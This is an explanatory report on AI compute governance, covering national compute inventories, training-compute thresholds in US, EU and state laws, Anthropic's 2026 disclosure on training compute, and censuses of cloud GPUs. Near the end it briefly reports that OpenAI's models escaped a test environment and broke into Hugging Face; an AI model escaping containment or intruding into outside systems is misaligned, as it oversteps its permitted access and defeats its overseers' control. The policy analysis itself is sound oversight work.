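The indicators that would help most with oversight largely require private data. A government can count graduates and search its own strategies for mentions of compute without companies' help, but it depends on operators to learn how much of a private cluster is in use, and on developers to learn how much computation went into a commercial model.

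Two of the indicators would also need changes before a regulator could rely on them. The first is the utilisation rate. The OECD defines it as the share of the available supply that people use, but the training formula uses the share of peak speed that the hardware reaches. A cluster can be fully booked all year and still run at a third of its peak speed, in which case using the OECD's figure in the formula would overestimate the result by a factor of three.

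The second is average training compute. Legal thresholds apply to single models, and an average can hide a model that exceeds them. If developers in a country trained 99 models with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each and one with 10<sup>26</sup>, the average would be about 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth of what the largest model used. For oversight, the OECD would also need to ask for the maximum or for the number of models in each size band.

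None of this was a mistake, because the OECD wrote the whole blueprint for economic planning. In the policy section, it asks officials whether laws create "red tape" for the users and providers of AI compute. In the blueprint, security means protecting machines from cyberattack, keeping the electricity supply reliable and coping with shortages of parts. The OECD asks whether training programmes teach the principles of trustworthy AI, but not what the largest clusters are training or whether the resulting models could be dangerous.

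### Stocktakes and plans since 2023

The OECD later put part of the blueprint into practice by measuring the AI compute available in public clouds. Before that, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, used the blueprint as a starting point for a wider audit. It commissioned the research firm Omdia to examine 55 countries on 25 indicators, covering both AI and other computing. The audit estimated that the United States had 29.3 million installed servers and China had 15.8 million. These figures are useful for the computing industry as a whole, but they do not show how many of the servers had accelerators. The institute urged countries with less developed computing sectors to review their national capacity. A year later, it still found that few leaders had the right information on their current compute and future needs.

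Britain has since come closer than most countries to the kind of plan the OECD had in mind. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. More than half of this will expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public AI supercomputers, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". An exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, but the roadmap doesn't specify the number format when it explains the term, so readers cannot safely compare the total with another country's. The evidence annex confusingly uses a nearly identical term, "exaFLOPs", for a number of operations rather than a rate. It reports that developers released 165 models in 2024 that each took more than 100,000 exaFLOPs, or 10<sup>23</sup> operations, to train.

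Public supercomputers are a very small part of Britain's total compute capacity. The annex's figures imply that the two flagship systems, Isambard-AI and Dawn, have a combined capacity of about 10 MW. The UK government expects the country to need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centres by 2030, which it describes as three times the data-centre capacity available in 2025. The flagships therefore made up about half a percent of the 2025 capacity, so even an accurate inventory of public supercomputers would have been nearly useless for estimating the national total.

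For the rest of the economy, the government relied on modelling by the consultancy McKinsey. In its annex, the UK government estimates demand for AI compute at 1.8 GW in 2024, rising to as much as 13.6 GW by 2035, and warns of a possible shortfall of 5 GW by 2030. The 2024 estimate is hard to reconcile with the roadmap. If the country had about 2 GW of data centres, mostly set up for ordinary business computing, AI can hardly have needed 1.8 GW, so the estimate probably includes other work.

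Under the assumptions used earlier for a 100 MW site, 6 GW could correspond to about 1.1 million to 3.9 million H100s. The 6 GW figure may be good enough for planning power lines, but a regulator could not use it to work out how many large clusters to expect.

In response to the government's earlier AI Opportunities Action Plan, the industry body techUK complained that the planned doubling of the AI Research Resource did not seem to be based on a deeper understanding of what the country needed. The roadmap and its annex partly address that complaint.

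One part of the British plan bears directly on oversight, because it guarantees computing time to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The institute can use this time to run its own tests, but the guarantee gives officials no information about the clusters that companies use to train their models.

Canada's plans put more weight on national control. The 2024 federal budget committed 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years to private data centres, public supercomputers and a fund that helps businesses pay for compute (OECD, *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, 2026). Up to half of the money is for the public supercomputers (Government of Canada, *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*). Applications to build a large national system opened on 15 April 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build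 large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026).

The Government of Canada estimates in its national AI strategy that the country's commercial users will need 5.5 GW of AI compute by 2030, though it cautions that estimates vary. It describes existing AI data centres and cloud services as largely foreign-owned and foreign-controlled, and wants an alternative under "Canadian control and Canadian law". The partnerships it is negotiating would provide 850 MW by 2030, about 15% of the estimated need. Much of the remainder would come from large cloud companies that also serve foreign customers, so capacity located in Canada could differ considerably from the capacity Canadians use. The strategy's compute section gives no figure for how much compute the country already has, which was the OECD's first question.

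Many other governments are buying compute. By June 2026, CNAS was tracking 185 government-backed AI projects, 59% of which involved infrastructure. Governments had announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Basic details are often missing even for these public projects. CNAS could not specify the accelerators for the planned machine in Galicia, and a shared facility at the University of Cape Town had not disclosed the type or number of its accelerators. Both are still in development, so the details may follow.

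The data on companies are weaker still. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, with data to 1 October 2026, treats its chip counts for national supercomputers as exact because their operators publish them, but its figures for large companies and specialised cloud providers are estimates or announced commitments.

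## How training-compute thresholds entered law and what has weakened them

Governments that could not count their chips could still regulate models, because a developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records. From 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. They assumed that models trained with more compute are more capable and potentially more dangerous, but that assumption has weakened. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models that advanced the frontier that year were trained with less compute than California's legal definition of a frontier model requires.

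### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The case for regulating AI through computing power starts with the fact that chips are physical objects. Developers need data, algorithms and compute, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy. Authorities can find and count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Five of the paper's 19 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, so the idea had some support inside the industry.

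A threshold for individual models also needs an argument that training compute is a sign of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention, but they also call it a very crude proxy for risk.

The main practical advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A large training run can tie up tens of thousands of chips, so the developer settles the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, and the rule of six converts these into FLOP. A capability test needs a trained model, so it comes too late to trigger rules that apply during training, such as how well the developer must protect the model from theft. The calculation also takes little effort, and a cloud provider can check how much computing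 a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

Training compute also tracked capability. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails when many people rely on it. But each step from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk is uncertain, and the uncertainty builds up. If, hypothetically, every step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be about 0.5. This is why Heim and Koessler do not want compute alone to determine which safety measures a developer must take.

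Lawmakers also wanted to spare universities and small companies, few of which could afford a very large training run. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips at about $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. These estimates are probably too low, because $70 million would buy about 39 million chip-hours at that price, and the chips would need to run at 72% of their 16-bit peak to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30% to 50%, which would raise the cost to between $100 million and $170 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a CNAS estimate within that range, about $155 million for 2024, along with a projection that the cost could fall to $31 million by 2029. Compute thresholds may therefore not exempt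 small developers for long.

### The rules and their present status

The main rules use figures that range over a factor of a thousand.

| Rule | Threshold | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developer had to notify the government and share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
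| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test the model and reduce its risks | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, plus the ability to generate certain kinds of content | Indication that a model is general-purpose | In use since 2025; not binding |
| California SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a cost above $100 million | Safety duties, with liability for harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
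| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Definition of a frontier model; fuller duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Duties similar to California's | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. The order set a much lower threshold for biological models because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. It also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, which would take about 100,000 H100s. At a third of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks. Because the cluster threshold was based on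 hardware speed, a national inventory could record the clusters it covered.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> remained in use, first in a short-lived export rule that also capped how many chips some countries could buy, and then in state laws. In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so it is unclear whether compute is used to decide which models qualify.

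The EU's figure is ten times lower and more flexible. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

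Lawmakers also had to decide which stages of training to count. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the large initial run. They argued that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that companies repeat it so often that recalculating the total each time would be a burden. This was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that developers rely so heavily on reinforcement learning. A law that left out reinforcement learning would give developers a reason to move work there from pre-training.

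California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a compute threshold with a cost test. Critics argued that without a way to update it, the threshold could become obsolete, capturing routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute figure and dropped the cost test.

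SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but reserves its fullest duties for large companies, defined by revenue. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. They acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

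New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a $100 million cost test and a special provision for models derived from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a comparable law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among these laws and similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The laws and bills mainly require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. If the compute threshold is wrong, several states will have much the same gap in their laws.

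### How a model can outperform its training compute

Sara Hooker, then head of a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made an early and detailed case against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes as methods improve, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. She cites Llama 3 8B, which in 2024 outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters.

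The two models differ less in training compute than in parameters, because Llama, the smaller model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and Llama about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so Llama, the better model, still used only about a fifth of the compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. They also argue that, with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model, but might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will cheat, but it does much less to answer Hooker's worry that the threshold figure will go out of date. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods gradually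 weaken the link between compute and capability.

A developer can also add capability after the main training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to do this: more computation at inference, distillation, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements are equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. By these estimates, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

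Inference is the hardest of these to account for in a training threshold. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can have it make many attempts and keep the best. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), warns that heavy use of inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. Ord reproduces a test in which performance kept improving as inference compute grew by a factor of 10,000. However, an older model given 100,000 times its usual compute might not make good use of most of it, and raising that limit takes substantial research.

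A model with 100 billion active parameters might normally answer a question in 1,000 tokens. If it used 10,000 times as many, one answer would take 10 million tokens and, at two operations per parameter for each token, about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Answering 50 million questions this way would take about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Offering that much reasoning to everyone would therefore require a very large stock of chips, but a small group that needed only a thousand good answers could easily get enough compute.

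If the legal total included inference, the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggests keeping the 10<sup>26</sup> figure and adding a lower threshold for some other systems. That would help if regulators could define those systems clearly, but they would still be regulating a model without knowing how people will use it.

Distillation also weakens compute thresholds. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. A teacher with a trillion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with it would take another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A student as large as the Swiss model Apertus, trained on as much text as Apertus was, would take 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>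 FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the text, the student's total would be 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below both the European and American thresholds.

New York's original bill addressed this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At $100 million to $170 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the student in this example would cost about $8 million to $14 million, so the bill would cover it. The provision works best when the same developer makes both the teacher and the student. An outsider who collects a public chatbot's answers may not know how much compute went into the chatbot, and a regulator may not know where the answers came from.

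### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods reduce the compute that every developer needs, including those not trying to avoid a threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. After 18 months it would be no more than Apertus used, so a public research project could train a model with that capability.

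Cost falls even faster because chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years, or rises by about 39% a year. If the two trends are independent, the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of about eight each year. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $12 million a year later and $1.4 million the year after that. The sixfold figure is an average, so these numbers may not hold for any single capability, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

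There is no obvious way to correct for this. A legislature would have to cut the threshold by a factor of six every year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep the number of regulated models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. A legislature could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example as a tenth of it. This keeps the number of regulated models fairly steady, but it also releases older models from oversight even though they are no safer.

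Supporters of thresholds have reasonably replied that regulators worry most about the newest and most capable models, because nobody yet knows what they can do. By the time cheaper methods bring the same capability to smaller developers, governments and companies have had a year or two to study it and prepare defences. As long as the leading developers kept using more compute for each new generation, a fixed threshold would still catch the models regulators worried about most.

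### Anthropic's disclosure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, undermined that reply on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability.

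According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. This rules out the easiest explanation, that the company had kept pre-training small and left a much larger post-training stage out of the count. backslashN also quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup>.

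Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat and Other Red Flags* reports that Claude 3.7, from early 2025, took just under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $100 million to $170 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, $30 million to $50 million would buy only about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Unless Anthropic got its computing unusually cheaply, the model's training compute was probably well below 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

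The disclosure also contrasts with the trend Heim and Koessler relied on, in which the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the largest models to about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. The comparison is imperfect because the trend describes exceptional models, while Kaplan's statement describes most of one company's releases. Still, an analyst who used the trend to estimate the compute behind a typical leading model would have guessed far too high.

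The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply to the LessWrong post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov had earlier assumed that the company trained its Opus 4 models in 8-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that it had used 16-bit arithmetic and half as much hardware, though both figures are an outsider's guesses. Older chips can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so an observer who knows exactly how many chips a developer used, but not which arithmetic, can still misjudge the training compute by a factor of two.

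Under California's SB 53, Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the law's requirements for releasing a new frontier model do not apply to a model below that threshold, even if it is one of the best in the world. The EU's threshold is less affected, because all the models that Kaplan describes could be under 10<sup>26</sup> and still above 10<sup>25</sup>, although a company that keeps improving its methods could eventually get below 10<sup>25</sup> too.

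backslashN draws a wider conclusion, that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters may fail because dangerous models will soon need too little compute to be noticed. Nesov's answer is that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival with those methods would still need 10<sup>26</sup> to match it. The answer buys time but not much of it, since another year of sixfold progress would bring the requirement down to about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

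### Thresholds as a first filter

The best remaining defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to identify which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold as an initial filter. Crossing it should alert the regulator and require the developer to study the model's risks, and the results should determine what the developer has to do. They compare it with the EU's law on online platforms, under which a service with 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks. The user count is an easy way to identify the largest services, and isn't meant to mark the point at which a service becomes dangerous.

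This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a harmless model can pass the next stage and its developer has lost only some time and money. It is a poor answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since those models never reach the tests that would have revealed the danger. It is therefore better to set a first filter too low than too high, and by that standard the EU chose a more sensible figure than California and New York. A lower threshold does create more work, because more models exceed it. The forecast for 2028 has about twice as many models above the EU's figure as above the American one, though it may overstate both counts if outside estimates of training compute have generally been too high.

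Updating the thresholds regularly would also help. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told California's advisers that a fixed rule could end up covering too many models, too few, or both at once. It also warned that legislators tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless someone campaigns for them. SB 53's annual review partly addresses this, but if the legislature takes a year to act on a recommendation, the compute needed for a given capability may have fallen sixfold by then.

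### Alternatives to counting compute

Capability tests measure something much closer to what regulators care about than training compute does. An evaluator can check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, regardless of how much compute went into it. But good tests are expensive, and the results depend on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out the model's abilities. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to test the model with fine-tuning and other enhancements applied, since users will have access to the improved version. Regulators cannot test every model, so they still need a cheap way to choose which ones to examine, and capability tests are better suited to following that initial screening than replacing it.

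Some alternatives adjust the compute figure. "Effective compute", for example, multiplies the operations a developer used by the efficiency of its methods relative to a baseline. A model that took 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with methods six times as efficient as the baseline would count as about 10<sup>26</sup>. This would account for algorithmic progress in principle, but only the developer can run the experiments needed to measure its efficiency, and its methods are among its most valuable secrets.

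Pretraining loss avoids some of that difficulty because it falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or better methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but named drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. It also depends on the text used to measure it, so regulators could not compare two companies without a shared test set.

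Other proposals apply the test to the company instead of the model. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and it does not fall when training methods improve. A rule based on revenue could cover every important model from a large developer, including those trained with little compute. It would miss a well-funded start-up with few sales and, unless lawmakers combined it with another test, would cover large companies that train nothing dangerous. SB 53 combines revenue with a compute threshold, but the compute threshold still determines which of a large developer's models count as frontier models. Changing that definition so that a large frontier developer's duties applied to all its leading models would close much of the gap that Kaplan's disclosure revealed.

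Thresholds could also use the number of users. This would pick out the models whose failure would affect the most people, but nobody knows the number before release, and a model that only its developer uses would never qualify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after the veto of SB 1047, considered measures based on developers, costs, models and impact, and favoured combining compute with other measures for most purposes. The OECD consulted the public on risk thresholds for advanced AI in 2024.

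The scope of SB 53 is again an open question in California. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold concerns the type of incident and the harm it causes, so a lower compute figure would not have made the incident reportable. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

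In November, California's government published recommendations that go well beyond transparency. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and before release, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. An updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). A rule on recursive self-improvement would depend on what a developer does with its chips, and inspectors would need to see how much of its research the developer has handed over to its models.

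## The first census of AI chips in public clouds and the case for territorial control

A government can inspect how a developer uses its chips only if it has legal power over the company or the data centre that houses them. Few states are home to a leading AI developer, but any state can host data centres. Location is therefore a promising basis for control, if officials know where the chips are. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the AI chips that public clouds rent out.

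### How the researchers counted

Three kinds of organisation run AI chips on a large scale: scientific supercomputing centres, companies with private clusters, and public cloud providers. The researchers chose to study public clouds, partly because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic did much of their training through partnerships with the largest providers, and partly because universities and smaller firms can also rent chips there.

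The census covered six providers: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. It used the providers' websites and customer pages to list every cloud region they had as of October 2023. A cloud region is a provider's group of linked data centres in one area. Customers have to pick a region before they rent chips, and the chips on offer differ by region, so these pages show which chips are where.

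The researchers checked each region for five NVIDIA chips. Three were successive top models: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023). The other two, the A800 and H800, were versions NVIDIA designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The United States later tightened those limits to cover them too. None of the six providers offered the A800 or H800 in any region.

This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but it shows only whether a region offers a chip, not how many it has or how many a customer can link into one cluster. For practical reasons, the researchers also excluded custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs. To fill some of the gaps, they interviewed ten experts from their own networks: five researchers, three people from large cloud providers and two from policy. None would or could give GPU counts, which providers treat as highly confidential, but they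 generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip than regions elsewhere.

### Where the chips were

The six providers had 187 regions in 39 economies. Customers could rent GPUs in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 economies.

| Location | All regions | With GPUs | With H100s | With A100s | With V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 |
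| EU members | 29 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Everywhere else | 95 | 43 | 0 | 13 | 38 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 9 | 48 | 81 |

The EU row sums the study's country figures because the study's EU subtotal does not match them. China had the most regions with GPUs, but 18 of its 27 offered nothing newer than the V100. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

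The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which summarises the census, also uses the number 101, but for all regions in OECD member countries, with or without GPUs. The match is a coincidence. The study's country figures add up to 101 regions in OECD members, of which only 52 had GPUs. By the OECD's reading, 13 of its 38 members hosted chips suited to training, four more had only chips suited to inference, and the other 21 had no AI chips in these public clouds. The OECD later adopted the method in its own working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025).

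A count of regions, like a count of supercomputers, is a poor measure of capacity. The United States had 22% of the regions with GPUs, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that the country hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025. Although the figures differ in date and coverage, the gap is so wide that treating the census as a ranking of capacity would badly understate the American lead.

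Finland's result shows how much the census depends on which providers and chips it counts. The census found one cloud region and no GPUs in Finland, although Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs. The census excluded LUMI because its chips come from AMD rather than NVIDIA and no cloud company runs it.

The researchers considered several reasons for the American lead in newer chips. Export controls explain why China's public clouds had no H100s, but not why most other countries had older chips too. New chips may reach American data centres first and spread later. Cloud providers also save money by concentrating training capacity at a few very large sites, and they built the first of these in the United States, where most of the early customers were. If the delay is the main cause, the gap should close with time, but if economies of scale matter more, the gap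 could last for decades and most states would never have much training to regulate.

### Three groups of countries

The researchers sorted countries by the newest chip on offer. The "Compute North" consists of the 17 economies with A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training. The "Compute South" consists of the 13 economies with only V100s, which the researchers consider better suited to inference. The "Compute Desert" is the rest of the world, which has no GPUs in the six providers' clouds.

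The names are only an analogy with the global North and South, and the groups do not follow income exactly. India is in the Compute North and Switzerland is in the Compute South. Belgium, Norway and the United Arab Emirates are in the Compute Desert, along with the world's poorest countries.

The line between training and inference chips is also less firm than the labels suggest. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, on V100s. By 2023 those chips were too slow for the largest new models, but developers could still train smaller ones on them. A grouping based on chip generations therefore has to change whenever the leading developers move to newer hardware, and the A100 is now six years old.

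The grouping matters because a state can enforce its rules more easily on infrastructure in its own territory. The cluster for a large training run has to be in some state's territory, and that state can inspect the building, fine the operator or cut off the electricity without asking another government. If a state tries to apply its law to a data centre abroad, the host may object and the orders may have no effect. As Lehdonvirta told TIME, if the infrastructure is on your territory, "then you can enforce compliance".

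On this argument, a country in the Compute North could require a developer to pass an audit of its algorithms and training data before training begins, and so influence which models reach the world market. A country in the Compute South would have less say over how developers build models, but could decide which ones run on local servers. The poorer countries in the Compute Desert could do neither. Lehdonvirta and colleagues see this divide as a new form of an old inequality.

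Host states do have the basic power that the argument attributes to them, but the claims about how far that power reaches are much less convincing, because developers can often choose where to train.

### Renting from abroad and moving the work

According to the experts in the study, developers outside the United States could usually send their training jobs to American regions with no significant loss of performance. A training run takes weeks, so it makes little difference if the data take a fraction of a second longer to arrive. Delays matter more for inference. A voice assistant, for example, responds noticeably more slowly if its server is on another continent, so companies prefer to run such services near their users.

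This is a problem for the governance argument because host states have more control over inference, which has to stay near its users, than over training, which can go elsewhere. If the Netherlands had required an audit for every large training run on its H100s in 2023, customers could have avoided it by switching to any of the eight American regions. If the United States had imposed the same rule, customers who needed H100s from these providers would have had only the Dutch region left, and it may not have had enough chips for all of them. A host's power over training therefore depends more on how few alternatives its customers have than on having the chips.

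Some developers cannot move so easily, because law or politics may prevent a public body from sending its data abroad. One interviewee thought that some European organisations needed to train GPT-4-level models on data that had to stay in Europe. A host state has more control over these customers, but public bodies that already follow local data rules are probably not the developers regulators worry about most.

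Developers who rent chips can also work in one country while the chips are in another. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development* describes Kenyan start-ups that work at night to rent overseas capacity when it costs less. If such a start-up used an American provider's data centre in Ireland, Kenya would have authority over the developer, Ireland over the building and the United States over the provider. The United States faced a similar problem with its export controls, because a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. In 2023 American officials were considering limits on such rentals as well.

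### Location, owner and chip vendor

In a second paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide "compute sovereignty", a country's control over the AI compute it depends on, into three levels. The first is how much AI compute the country has on its territory, the second is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the third is the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

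They repeated the census with three European providers added: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine providers, which represent about 70% of the global market, had 225 regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the results by location, and The Decoder gives them by owner. The figures for chip vendors are less certain because they come from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a short summary on a site for charts.

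| Level | Findings |
|---|---|
| Location | 33 countries had regions with accelerators: 24 had chips suited to training and 9 had only chips suited to inference. There were 26 such regions in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. |
| Owner | American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. |
| Chip vendor | Only the United States and China had accelerators from domestic vendors. American vendors supplied over 95% of accelerators. |

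The ranking changes greatly from one level to the next. The EU had 27 regions with accelerators, slightly more than the United States, but foreign companies ran at least 21 of them. American companies ran 87 regions, at least 61 of which were outside the United States. The United States therefore had a fifth of the regions by location but two-thirds by ownership.

The number of countries with training chips grew from 17 to 24, which gives some support to the idea that new chips spread with time, though part of the growth may come from wider coverage. In South America, the 2023 census had found GPUs in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, but the later one found AI compute only in Brazil. All four countries had only V100s in 2023, so providers may have stopped renting them out, or the researchers may have stopped counting them.

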